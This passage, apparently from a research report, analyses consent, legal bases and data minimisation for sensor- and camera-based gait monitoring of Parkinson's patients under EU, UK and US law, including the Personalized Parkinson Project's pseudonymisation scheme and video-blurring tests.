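*Dynamic consent* makes withdrawal easier by letting patients pause a recording, delete part of it, or change who can see it, usually through an app, without quitting altogether. The wearables review recommends it, but adds that more settings make a device harder to use for people with few digital skills. *IoT2Wallets* tested such a system with data from 18 people with Parkinson's disease, who wore two devices for 12 nights. A digital wallet managed access to the data, and a shared ledger recorded activity without storing the medical data itself. However, the 20 people who rated its ease of use were all healthcare professionals, so the ratings don't show whether someone with a tremor could revoke access. The pilot's medical database was also unencrypted, which left the data with little protection against unauthorized access despite the detailed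 consent controls.

### Patients who lose capacity

Parkinson's disease can impair thinking as well as movement, so a participant may understand a study when she joins but not two years later. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity relates to a particular decision at a particular time. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. A participant might therefore be able to consent to a two-minute turning test but not to worldwide sharing of two years of data. Staff should seek her consent at a time when her medication is working.

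Researchers disagree about what to do when a participant loses capacity. The Dutch study described at the end of this section stops following such people but keeps the data it already has. In the Toronto care homes, substitute decision-makers consented for residents, and the residents also had to show that they were willing. The Dutch rule protects people from recording they can no longer understand, but the data will contain less about late-stage disease, when freezing is most common and data is most useful for training models. The Toronto approach includes those patients, but it relies on relatives to guess what they would have wanted. Researchers could reduce the guesswork by asking participants at the start whether to continue recording if they lose capacity. They could still stop if the person later seems distressed by the device.

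### Family, visitors and care workers

A patient who films at home can't consent on behalf of her husband or a visiting plumber. If she films them for her own purposes, the GDPR's household exemption usually applies. The exemption doesn't cover a clinic that collects the same footage, so the clinic needs a lawful basis for holding images of people who aren't its patients, and it has to inform them where it can.

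Getting written consent from every visitor is unrealistic, and asking Ines to collect it would make an ill person responsible for enforcing the rules in her own home. A sign by the door informs visitors, but they may have no real choice if the alternative is not visiting her. It is better to record only when she is alone, or to have the device discard everyone else's image before storing anything. Someone who lives with her should have more say than a visitor, because he can't avoid the camera by leaving. If he refuses, the clinic should offer to test Ines there.

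The main US health privacy law protects information about patients, so a visitor in the background usually has no rights under it. Martinez-Martin and colleagues note that state laws on recording conversations are likely to apply if a sensor picks up sound. Some of these laws require everyone in the conversation to consent to the recording.

### Consent to care, consent to research and the legal basis for data

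Suppose Ines agrees to let the clinic film her as she turns. She has consented to a medical test, but the clinic may have a different legal basis for storing the video. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR also generally bans processing health data, so the clinic needs an exception as well as a legal basis. A hospital can usually rely on its public duties or legitimate interests as the legal basis, together with the exception for providing health care.

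If a university then wants to use the video in a study, research ethics normally requires it to ask Ines whether she will take part. Her consent may still not be the university's legal basis for processing the video. UK universities and NHS bodies typically rely on the research being a task in the public interest, even when every participant has signed a consent form.

If Ines changes her mind, what happens to her data depends on the legal basis for processing it. If the basis was consent, the organisation must stop the processing that depended on it. If it was a public task, she can stop taking part, but the organisation may be entitled to keep what it has already collected. A form containing the words "you can withdraw your consent at any time" may therefore wrongly lead her to expect that her data will be deleted.

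US ethics boards can waive consent for research if the study poses minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Martinez-Martin and colleagues think many sensor studies in hospitals could qualify if privacy is the main risk. But the attack experiments are a reason for boards not to assume this risk is minimal just because the files have no names. Martinez-Martin and colleagues also recommend telling patients about the sensors even where the law doesn't require consent.

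### Optional sensors and free refusal

A diagnostic model that works with any subset of its sensors lets a patient refuse the camera and still get a result. This can make consent freer, but only if the patient's care continues and someone explains how leaving out the camera will change the result.

Suppose the full set of sensors catches 90 of 100 freezes and the set without a camera catches 85. Ines can decide whether avoiding the camera is worth missing five more freezes. If the set without a camera catches only 60, she may agree to be filmed even if she hates it. Her consent could still be legally valid, since patients who decline a brain scan also get a less certain diagnosis. But she is under pressure, and calling the camera "optional" on the form hides that pressure. The Australian survey suggests that most people would give in, because respondents cared much more about accuracy than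 about avoiding a camera.

A clinic can relieve some of this pressure by making up the lost accuracy with, for example, a longer examination or a second leg sensor. The pressure is hardest to defend when the clinic could easily do this and doesn't, or when the camera is there mainly to collect training data for the developer. In the latter case, Ines should be able to refuse the training use and still have the test.

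Telling patients how accuracy changes with their choice of sensors requires testing many combinations. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of at least one sensor from a set of *n*, so three sensors give seven, and the 13 motion sensors that Lin and colleagues started with would give 8,191. Nobody will test all of those on enough patients, so a clinic should offer a few combinations that the developer has tested. Ines could learn almost nothing about the accuracy of her own combination from an average over all of them.

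Her refusal could also affect the result in a way she doesn't expect. If sicker patients declined the camera more often in the training data, a model could learn to treat a missing video as a sign of disease. Removing sensors at random during training, as Cai and Hong did, should weaken that association. Developers would still have to check the model on people who refused, because they may differ from people whose video was removed at random.

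The law gives patients some protection against being penalised outright for refusing consent. A US health provider generally can't make treatment conditional on signing a privacy authorisation, although it can for treatment in a research study. Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to be valid if a service is conditional on it and doesn't need the data use it covers. Neither rule guarantees that patients who refuse will get an equally accurate result. Where consent is required, Hogan Lovells' *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, a law firm's guide, tells health systems to disable the technology for people who decline or withdraw it.

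### EU and UK law

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If a clinic replaces Ines's name with a code and keeps the key, the data are *pseudonymised* and the clinic must still follow the GDPR. The law stops applying only if the data are anonymous. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data may count as personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the person. The attack experiments matter here because a laboratory that holds raw movement data and could get a named reference recording has a weaker case for calling the data anonymous.

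The EU is considering changes to its data protection law. The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, but the member states rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They accepted another proposal, which would let organisations develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Under their text, developers could also use sensitive data for training, subject to added safeguards. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation". None of this is law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027.

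The EU has already passed a law that may affect Ines's recordings more. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which establishes the European Health Data Space, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make that data available for approved secondary uses. According to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), these include training and testing algorithms in medical devices. A flyer by SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's digital agency, lists data from medical devices and wellness apps among the types covered. Users will need a permit and will have to work in a secure environment, from which they may take only non-personal results. The regulation bans using the data to set insurance terms, make job offers or re-identify anyone.

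Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use of their data at any time without giving a reason. This gives them much less control than consent would, because people who never hear about the scheme will be included by default. Opting out also won't undo access that the authorities have already approved. According to a 2024 Council of the EU document, member states may override opt-outs for certain public-interest purposes if the exceptions are justified and proportionate. The secondary-use rules apply from March 26, 2029, or two years later for some data, such as genetic data, so Ines can't rely on them yet.

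The UK is outside this system and has its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows people to consent to an area of scientific research when the exact purposes aren't yet known, and its definition of research includes commercial work. This makes it easier to reuse gait recordings for models not yet planned, but participants will know less about what they are agreeing to. Under a separate duty of confidentiality, NHS staff usually need a patient's agreement or special approval before sharing identifiable records outside the care team. Patients in England can also opt out of most uses of their confidential information for research and planning, although this does not cover anonymised data.

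### US law and the gap for consumer devices

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most health providers, and companies that handle patient data for them. They can use a patient's data to treat them without written authorisation. To use it for research, they need the patient's authorisation unless they have a waiver or one of a few exceptions applies. HIPAA places no limits on de-identified data.

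HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. One is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Gait isn't on the list, so a hospital might conclude that a nameless file of raw leg movement passes, though Nebeker and colleagues would count the movement itself as a biometric. The other way is for an expert to determine that the risk of the data's recipients identifying someone is very small. Martinez-Martin and colleagues give the example of someone labelling video at a secure terminal that prevents copying it or combining it with other data. The same video could fail the test if anyone could download it. The second method fits motion data better because it takes into account what an attacker could do.

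Whether HIPAA applies also depends on who holds the data. If a clinic gives a patient a watch and hires its maker to process the readings, the maker must follow HIPAA. If the patient buys the same watch in a shop, the maker usually doesn't have to. If she then sends her readings to the clinic, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the maker's. Interviews by Deeney and colleagues suggest that many patients won't know this.

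Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead users, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell people when their data is leaked or shared without authorisation. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before collecting or inferring health data that isn't needed for a service the customer requested. Both that act and California's main privacy law list gait patterns as biometric data if they contain identifying information. Illinois's biometrics law doesn't list gait, and it excludes information captured from patients in a health care setting. The legal protection for a shop-bought watch's record of Ines's walk therefore depends on which state she lives in.

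| Law | Who must follow it | Can they train a model without consent? | What Ines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Nearly anyone who handles personal data in the EU | Sometimes, under a research exception with safeguards | Object or ask for deletion, with limits for research |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Holders and users of health data in the EU | Yes, with a permit and in a secure environment | Opt out, with national exceptions |
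| UK law | As under the GDPR, plus a duty of confidentiality | Sometimes, with special approval if the records are identifiable | As under the GDPR, plus England's opt-out |
| HIPAA | Insurers, most providers and their contractors | Yes, with a waiver or de-identified data | Revoke an authorisation she has signed |
| Washington's health data act | Most companies outside HIPAA that hold consumers' health data | Only if the service she asked for needs it | Withdraw consent and demand deletion |

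### Retention, training and withdrawal

A clinic may have to keep Ines's test result for years as part of her medical record, but that doesn't mean it must keep the raw video as long. Hogan Lovells warns that the longer a health system keeps recordings, the more it stands to lose in a breach, and that lawyers may obtain them for use in court. Ines might want the video herself if she later disputes the diagnosis. A reasonable compromise is to set a separate deletion deadline for each kind of file and let her ask for a copy before the clinic deletes the video. Each deadline should depend on what the data is for. The wearables review argues that a device meant only to detect a cardiac arrest would not be justified in storing data afterwards without the person's permission, whereas long-term monitoring needs a long record.

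Training a product is a different purpose from treating Ines, so the form should include a separate question about it. Her answer matters more than it does for most other uses because training is hard to reverse. The developer can delete her file if she withdraws before training, but after training her recording has already influenced the model's settings, and deleting the file won't change them. To remove that influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without her recording or use a technique that approximates retraining.

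The law doesn't clearly entitle her to this. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a trained model isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators may order a developer to delete a model built on unlawfully processed data. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. These remedies are for companies that broke the rules, and Ines's clinic may not have broken any.

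Retraining for every withdrawal would be expensive. GaitFM's training data came from about 4,000 participants, and if 1% of them withdrew each year, the developer would have to retrain 40 times a year. It could instead leave all the withdrawn recordings out of the training data for the next scheduled version. Before Ines agrees, the developer should tell her the last date on which withdrawing would keep her recording out of a model, and how long it will keep using a version that includes it.

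Copies in other laboratories are even harder to remove. The São Paulo team can take its files off the public repository, but it can't delete copies that others have downloaded. The right to withdraw therefore depends heavily on how the researchers share the data.

### Controlled access and open data

Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to submit plans for sharing their data. Researchers can restrict access for privacy reasons, but Nebeker and colleagues criticize the policy for giving no guidance on judging the risk of detailed sensor data. They argue that raw motion signals can identify people, so removing names isn't enough. Better consent forms won't solve this, because a form can describe only the risks known at the time, and participants have no control over the data once others have them. Contracts that forbid re-identification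 are also weak, because most include no process for enforcing the ban, and the usual penalty, loss of NIH funding, doesn't deter people who receive none.

Nebeker and colleagues write that the aim is "to share more wisely". They want researchers to share totals, such as step counts, where those are enough. Where they aren't, they suggest that funders consider requiring a repository that checks who gets access. They also call for consent forms that mention re-identification, enforceable contracts, and real penalties for misuse.

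Their case for restricting access to datasets relies partly on WristPrint's misleading 96% figure, but it would still be strong if the figure were much lower. Researchers can't recall a public dataset if attacks improve, so it is safer to restrict access first and open it later if the risk turns out to be small.

Openness also benefits patients. Large shared collections such as NHANES have led to discoveries that no single clinic could have made. Sharing also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Sifat and colleagues found the recording-site problem in WearGait-PD because they had its data. Access committees take time and may favour well-known universities over a student with a good idea. Participants who have put up with weeks of recording may also want as many researchers as possible to use their data.

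Some of these benefits don't require raw signals. Sifat and colleagues needed only walkway summaries, but Wang and colleagues' predictions depended on patterns that daily averages remove. It makes sense to publish a coarse version and restrict the rest, as Morgan and colleagues did with their recordings from the sensor-equipped house. The only clinical facts in the open version are whether each person has Parkinson's disease and whether they have a deep brain stimulator, an implant that treats its symptoms. Morgan and colleagues are confident that this version is "effectively anonymous", but with only 12 patients, the stimulator could single someone out if few of them had one.

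### Two years of watch data in the Netherlands

A Dutch study of early Parkinson's disease had to deal with nearly all of these problems. As described in *The Personalized Parkinson Project* (Bloem, Marks and colleagues, 2019), it set out to recruit 650 people diagnosed within the previous five years. Participants would make three day-long hospital visits and wear a watch for up to 23 hours a day for two years. The watch records movement, pulse, skin conductance, temperature and light, among other things. Each person could produce up to 16,790 hours of data over two years, whereas half an hour of walking was enough to make Koffman and colleagues' attack much more accurate.

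The consent process involves more than signing a form. A study assessor speaks to each volunteer by phone at least twice and checks their capacity to consent by discussing their decision and the reasons for it. The assessor checks again at the first visit and each yearly visit, and a carer can report a marked decline in between. A panel of 20 patients advises the team. Participants can refuse to have their examinations filmed, and the team doesn't share the videos it makes, but participants must accept the watch to stay in the study. This requirement is easier to justify in a study than in a clinic, because someone who declines to take part still has their own neurologist.

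Outside researchers must submit a plan to a review committee and sign a contract that bars them from selling the raw data or trying to identify participants. If a new use goes beyond the original consent form, participants must consent again, even if the committee approves the use.

The study's pseudonyms are its most unusual feature. In an ordinary study, each participant has one code, so two laboratories can combine their files by matching codes. van Gastel, Jacobs and Popma (2021), in *Data Protection Using Polymorphic Pseudonymisation in a Large-Scale Parkinson’s Disease Study*, describe a system that gives every research group a different code for the same person. A simplified version works like this:

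1. Ines has the hidden number 7.
2. For group A, one server multiplies it by 3 and another by 5, so group A knows her as 105.
3. For group B, the servers use 2 and 11, so group B knows her as 154.
4. If group A sends back a new result under 105, the servers can convert the code, and group B receives the result under 154.

The servers do this without seeing the 7, because ElGamal encryption lets them multiply a number while it is still encrypted. With ordinary numbers, the groups could work out the relationship, since everyone's two codes would have the same ratio. The real system uses arithmetic in which working backwards is meant to be infeasible. Its codes are 65 characters long, though staff use shorter ones on test tubes.

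The data themselves are encrypted too. According to PEP's *Latest news*, a page by the system's developers, an intruder would have to break into at least two of three servers to read them. One administrator decides which data a group may see, and another decides who belongs to the group. A single support account, like the one that gave intruders access to Verkada's cameras, would not be enough to read the data.

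However, separate codes can't hide what is in the files. If groups A and B both receive Ines's watch data for the same week, they can match her files by comparing the recordings, without any gait-recognition model. van Gastel and colleagues acknowledge that rich data can act as a permanent pseudonym. The study therefore also depends on giving each group only the data it needs, keeping the analysis in a secure environment, and enforcing the contracts.

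Verily, the watch's maker and a sister company of Google, helped fund the project, which cost 13 million euros according to the Journal of Parkinson's Disease. It receives the watch data before the research groups do. Verily knows each watch's serial number but not who is wearing it. It still receives their movement data, so a contract has to rule out matching that data with recordings from elsewhere.

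Two early incidents showed how easily people can undermine such a system. When a few brain scans lost their codes, the scanner operator wasn't worried, because the participants would return a year later and their new scans would show which old ones were theirs. Recruitment staff also encouraged participants to announce on social media that they had joined. Such a post could reveal that the person had Parkinson's disease and was in the database, and if it included the date of a hospital visit, it could help someone find their record.

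## Legal and ethical analysis of whether each sensor is necessary

Under the GDPR, a clinic may collect only the data its purpose requires, even if a patient would agree to more. A clinic that runs a gait test therefore needs a reason for every device it uses, and the patient's consent to being filmed is not enough to justify a camera.

### Data minimisation and design in the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Recital 39, in the explanatory text before the articles, adds that organisations should process personal data only if they couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

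The word "adequate" sets a lower limit on data collection. The ICO tells UK organisations, which follow the same principle, to work out the minimum they need and hold that much but no more. A clinic that recorded only ten seconds of turning to protect Ines's privacy, and so missed her freezing, could breach the principle by collecting too little data.

Article 25 adds two duties. *Data protection by design* means building safeguards into a system from the planning stage. *Data protection by default* means that a system's default settings must limit processing to what is necessary. The EU's privacy regulators explain both in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (EDPB, 2020). Article 25 doesn't prescribe any particular technology, so it doesn't ban cameras, but an organisation should check whether less data, or less detailed data, would be enough. If it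 buys off-the-shelf software, it should switch off functions that don't fit its purpose. For example, a clinic that buys an any-subset model with the video input on by default should turn it off unless it needs video.

These duties fall on the clinic and only indirectly on the manufacturer, so the clinic has the most influence when it writes its purchasing specification. It also has to keep up with the technology on the market, because a camera it needs today may become unnecessary in two years if someone sells a product that works as well without one. The clinic can take cost into account when choosing between effective safeguards, but the EDPB doesn't accept cost as a reason to have none.

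### The US "minimum necessary" rule

HIPAA's rule is narrower. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), organisations must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the minimum necessary health information. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers requests made to other organisations that handle health data but doesn't mention recording patients, so it gives a clinic little reason to ask whether it needs a camera.

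The rule also has an exception for treatment. Ines's neurologist doesn't have to trim her video before sending it to a specialist who is treating her. If the clinic sends her records to an insurer to get paid, it must leave out what the insurer doesn't need. The rule still covers uses inside the clinic, but the clinic's policy can let everyone involved in her treatment see the entire record if the policy explains why they need it. If Ines signs an authorisation for research, the rule doesn't apply to the uses she has authorised.

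NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services on health information, recommended that HIPAA's minimum necessary standard continue to exempt disclosures for treatment. The exemption makes sense when doctors share information with each other, because a specialist often can't say in advance which details will matter. But it is a poor reason to record more data than any doctor will look at.

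### Four steps for one camera

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, publishes a test of necessity and proportionality. The short version, EDPS (2020), has eight steps. The longer toolkit, EDPS (2017), is for people who draft or review EU laws, so a clinic doesn't have to follow it, but the reasoning can still be applied to a gait test in four steps.

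The clinic begins by stating its purpose specifically enough to check each sensor against it, such as "counting freezes in a two-minute turning test, to decide whether to change Ines's medication." A purpose as vague as "assessing gait" would justify almost any sensor. Measuring arm swing contributes little to counting freezes. It may help a doctor decide whether she has Parkinson's, but that is a separate purpose, and the clinic must assess separately whether the measurement is necessary for it.

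The clinic then asks what the camera adds to the other sensors. Suppose the camera alone catches 84 of 100 freezes, the leg sensor alone catches 86, and the two together catch 88. The camera adds only two freezes to what the leg sensor catches, and the leg sensor adds only four to what the camera catches. Each looks almost dispensable as long as the other stays. These numbers alone are therefore a weak guide to which one to remove, and the clinic also has to know which one intrudes more.

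The third step is to look for a less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. The clinic could use only the leg sensor, point the camera below the waist, or have software count the freezes live without saving any video. In *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025) recommend that if several systems perform comparably, a hospital should choose the one that collects the least data and is least obtrusive. They prefer radar to video because it doesn't produce a recognisable picture. Radar data from a single bedroom still identifies the patient, though, because staff know who sleeps there.

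A less intrusive sensor is an equivalent replacement only if it performs comparably well. Lahr and colleagues cite a nursing-home study of radar fall detection in which more than half of the alarms were false. If a camera gave far fewer false alarms, the radar would not be an equivalent replacement. Martinez-Martin and colleagues similarly note that thermal imaging can hide who someone is but may also lose features that a project needs.

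A clinic can also keep a sensor but use it less. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* compares a device that tracks the wearer's location continuously with one that shares their location only after detecting a cardiac arrest. An ambulance crew needs the location only after an arrest. Similarly, a home camera could record only when Ines's leg sensor detects a possible freeze, although it would then miss any freeze the leg sensor missed.

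Finally, the clinic weighs the remaining benefit against the intrusion. Under the EDPS guide, the intrusion depends on how many people a measure affects, what data it processes and for how long, and whether the data allow precise conclusions about private life. Two minutes of filming in a clinic would involve few people and reveal little about Ines's home life. A month of filming in her kitchen would record her husband, their visitors and the household's routines, so a camera that passes this test in the clinic could fail it at home.

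The law does not specify how much accuracy justifies how much recording. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) translate the legal terms into engineering ones. Necessity means finding the smallest set of inputs that achieves acceptable performance, and proportionality means that any further data must bring a meaningful gain. They acknowledge that these ideas are hard to apply when more data, possibly much more, makes a model only slightly more accurate. The clinic has to decide what performance is acceptable, and it should do so before seeing the results so that it cannot choose a threshold to justify equipment it already owns.

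### The case for switching off the camera

If a good comparison finds that a model without the camera diagnoses patients as well as one with it, the clinic can no longer say that it needs to film people for diagnosis. Patients' consent doesn't justify filming them, because data minimisation also applies to data collected with consent. The money already spent on the camera doesn't justify it either.

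This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how likely a leak is or how accurately someone could identify Ines from her walk. Even a small risk is not worth taking if the patient gets nothing in return. The GDPR makes the clinic responsible for showing that it needs the data, so Ines doesn't have to prove that the camera harms her.

Cameras can also make patients uncomfortable even when no data leaks. In *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a study of Oxevision in a high-secure psychiatric hospital, most patients minded the camera more than the check on their breathing. Some slept under the covers or changed in the bathroom to avoid it. If another sensor could check their breathing equally well, the camera would cause this discomfort for no medical benefit.

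The argument covers only the purpose that the comparison tested. A neurologist may reasonably want video when the model's result contradicts the physical examination, but that justifies filming only the patients with conflicting results. Staab and colleagues describe a method of this kind, in which a hospital first collects a little data and asks for more only if the model remains uncertain. If 1,000 patients wore a leg sensor and the model was uncertain about 150, the clinic would film only those 150. However, some patients would have to repeat the test, and if the model was confident but wrong, the clinic would fail to film a patient who needed it.

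### When dropping a sensor does harm

A missed diagnosis can harm a patient more than being filmed for two minutes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have Parkinson's disease, and removing the camera lowers the share detected from 90% to 88%. The clinic would miss eight more people, whose treatment might start months late. Avoiding that would mean filming all 1,000 patients for two minutes each. For a first diagnosis, this seems justified, provided the clinic deletes the video promptly and offers an alternative to those who refuse. Filming seems harder to justify for a monthly summary of freezing of gait in a patient who is already diagnosed, because the same drop in accuracy would matter less and the camera would probably be in the patient's home.

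The GDPR allows this judgement. The EDPB mentions faulty diagnosis as one of the dangers of inaccurate data, and a clinic that removed sensors until its results became unreliable would have inadequate data. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject any rule to use as few sensors as possible regardless of harm to patients, but the case for switching off a camera that adds nothing to the diagnosis still holds.

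A small average loss can also hide a large one for some patients. Suppose 900 people with Parkinson's walk unaided and 100 use a walking frame. If removing the camera leaves detection at 90% in the first group but cuts it to 70% in the second, the overall rate falls by only two points, to 88%. But the clinic would miss 20 more people, all of whom use frames.

The clinic can discover this only by checking each group separately. It could then keep the camera for people with frames, but they would give up more privacy than other patients to get an equally accurate result. It would be better to train the leg-sensor model on more people with frames, though this would mean recording more volunteers. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that trimming training data can cause a different problem, because it tends to remove data resembling the majority, which leaves minorities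 more exposed to privacy risks.

Neither the EU's medical-device regulation nor its AI Act requires a camera, though developers may also object that regulators demand accurate devices. The medical-device regulation requires a product to be safe and effective and to perform as its manufacturer intends. The AI Act's rules for high-risk medical AI, which have yet to take effect, call for appropriate accuracy and sufficiently representative training data. A manufacturer can sell a leg-sensor model that catches 88% of cases if it states and proves that figure and shows that the benefits outweigh the risks.

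These laws do give developers a reason to record more people, because showing that a model works for patients with walking frames requires recordings of enough such patients. That doesn't mean every volunteer must wear or face every device. The laws also limit what a clinic can change by itself. If a manufacturer has tested a product only with its camera, a clinic that unplugs the camera is using the product in a way that nobody has shown to be safe. The manufacturer needs to test the camera-free version before clinics adopt it.

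### Why counting sensors is not enough

One camera can intrude on privacy more than three motion sensors do. Staab and colleagues call the number of data items a naive measure of privacy risk because it ignores how the items relate to each other. A second leg sensor may reveal almost nothing new about Ines, while one camera can reveal her face, home and visitors.

*Intelligent ICU for Autonomous Patient Monitoring Using Pervasive Sensing and Deep Learning* describes intensive-care rooms equipped with a camera, three body-worn accelerometers, a light sensor and a microphone that recorded only sound levels. The researchers seem to have expected objections mainly to the camera. To protect privacy, they put up signs about the recording, fitted the camera with a sliding lens cover, and let nurses and family caregivers stop the recording or delete scenes. Removing two accelerometers would have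 eliminated more sensors than removing the camera, but would probably have done less for privacy.

Researchers have also been wary of cameras in homes. Among the studies reviewed in *Unobtrusive Health Monitoring in Private Spaces*, none that monitored people in real homes for more than a month used a video camera.

But a camera isn't always the most intrusive option. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* mentions a hospital survey in which patients and families found video less intrusive than having an observer in the room, although the number of respondents wasn't reported. Systems without cameras can also put pressure on people. *Conflicting Aims and Values in the Application of Smart Sensors*, an ethical analysis of rehabilitation for older patients, calls the monitoring of everyday activities highly intrusive. It cites a study in which people with chronic lung disease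 were 26% more active than average during their first few days with a sensor. Ines might also tire herself out to produce good numbers, which would mislead her neurologist.

Article 25 of the GDPR applies minimisation to the amount of data an organisation collects, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. The EDPB adds that "amount" includes the type of data and the level of detail. The GDPR therefore doesn't favour fewer modalities as such. A clinic that drops the pressure walkway but keeps every video for ten years may do worse on minimisation than one that uses all three devices and deletes the video the same day.

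Access to data matters as much as its storage. In the EDPB's example of a hospital, only the staff treating a patient can open the patient's file by default. Once the patient has been discharged and billed, only a few people in each department keep access, so that they can answer medical queries. Ines's clinic could restrict access to her gait recordings in the same way without removing any sensors.

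Still, deletion schedules and access limits work only if staff and suppliers follow them. Removing a sensor doesn't depend on their compliance, because data that was never recorded can't be leaked. If two designs diagnose equally well, the one that never films the patient is therefore safer than one that relies on deleting the video later.

### Filming 200 volunteers to spare 50,000 patients

A sensor used only in training records volunteers instead of patients. Suppose a developer films 200 volunteers wearing leg sensors and uses the video to train a model that needs only leg-sensor data. If clinics then use the model on 50,000 patients, only the 200 volunteers will have been filmed. If the model also needed a camera at inference, the total would be 50,200.

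The amount of video falls less. If the developer films each volunteer for two hours to catch enough freezes, it collects 400 hours. Filming 50,000 patients for two minutes each would have added about 1,667 hours, so the training-only design cuts the total by about 81%. The cut would be smaller if volunteers were filmed for longer, as they might be in a home study.

None of this reduces the intrusion on each volunteer. The developer films them for as long as before, and may keep their videos for years, label them by hand and share them with other laboratories. The model may also reveal who was in its training data. Staab and colleagues note that a model trained on fewer people can be more likely to memorise details about each of them. Adding random noise during training can limit this, but the model then usually needs more data to reach the same accuracy, so the developer might have to recruit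 300 volunteers instead of 200.

The volunteers also benefit less, since their videos mainly help future patients, while Ines's video might help her own doctor. The developer must still justify the filming, even though many people are glad to contribute. The GDPR's special rules for research also require data minimisation.

The developer therefore has to apply the necessity test to the volunteers separately. It should compare its model with one trained on leg-sensor data alone. If the two perform equally well, filming the volunteers was unnecessary, unless experts needed the video to label the freezes. If the video helps, the developer should check whether 100 volunteers would be enough, whether it could film only their legs, and when it can delete the footage.

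The privacy benefit also depends on whether clinics stop using their cameras. If they don't, the developer will have filmed 200 more people without sparing anyone. If the leg-sensor model works badly for people with walking frames, volunteers with frames may have accepted the intrusion for a product that mostly benefits others. Developers can reduce that unfairness by recruiting volunteers who resemble future patients and checking that the finished model works for them.

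### What the law requires and what ethics recommends

A US clinic could comply with HIPAA's minimum necessary rule and still film people without a good medical reason. EU law requires a clinic to justify the filming, but leaves some of the hardest judgements to the clinic.

| Question | GDPR | HIPAA's minimum necessary rule | Ethical recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a clinic film patients if another sensor works as well and intrudes less? | Not for that purpose | The rule doesn't limit what it records | Use the less intrusive sensor |
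| Must it use the fewest devices? | No | No | No, compare how much each intrudes |
| Must it accept a less accurate diagnosis to protect privacy? | No fixed answer, since it must weigh both | No | Depends on the harm of an error and the patient's wishes |
| Who can see the recordings? | People who need them for their work | Treating staff can see everything if clinic policy justifies it | As few people as care allows |
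| Must it review its choice of sensors? | Yes, regularly | The rule doesn't cover this choice | Yes, including when the patient's health changes |

Finally, Lahr and colleagues recommend that hospitals reconsider monitoring whenever a patient's condition changes. For example, a patient who has recovered from an operation may no longer need a bed sensor. Despite their concern for privacy, they also argue that unobtrusive sensors should become standard for people with dementia who are likely to fall.

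Patients may also disagree with an expert about which sensor is less intrusive. Martinez-Martin and colleagues caution against assuming that people value data privacy above everything else. Ines may prefer two minutes on camera to fastening a strap around her leg while her hands are shaking. If both methods work for her, the clinic should let her choose and leave the other device off.

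## Tests of protections that keep the sensor

A clinic that needs its camera can still alter the video so that it reveals less, or limit where the data go. Ines would get the full test with either protection. If such a protection removed most of the risk without much harm to the diagnosis, the case for dropping a sensor would be much weaker.

### Blurring

A camera records where a person is walking, which motion sensors can't do. Moore, McMeekin and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing remote fall risk*, had ten healthy adults walk around a university campus for about ten minutes each, wearing camera glasses and a motion sensor on the lower back. When one of them climbed stairs, the difference in timing between left and right steps more than doubled, and step time became four times as variable. A doctor with only the sensor data could mistake these changes for a sign of disease, but the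 video would show that the person was climbing stairs.

The glasses also film strangers, letters and phone screens. To hide these, software searches each frame for people, paper with text, and screens, then blurs a box around each one it finds, with a 50-pixel margin. The researchers propose deleting the original before anyone watches it. In a sample they checked by hand, the software had completely hidden 98.6% of people, 94.7% of screens and 91.8% of text.

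Those percentages count appearances in single frames. A stranger in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, so on average about four would leave part of that person visible, and a neighbour could recognise them from one clear view of their face. The blurring also doesn't hide the wearer's own home, routes or gait. Moore and colleagues didn't test whether blurring makes fall-risk assessments worse, but the effect is probably small because stairs and kerbs stay visible.

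Standard blurring software can do much worse on clinic video. *SecurePose* (Bajpai and Aravamuthan, 2026) tested six common face detectors on iPad videos of 116 young people with cerebral palsy walking down a hallway. The detectors found only 28% to 59% of the faces. The paper's own program, also called SecurePose, first locates the body's joints, then uses the neck and spine to locate the head. It found 99.0% of the faces, and a person could correct the rest by checking each video for about 25 seconds.

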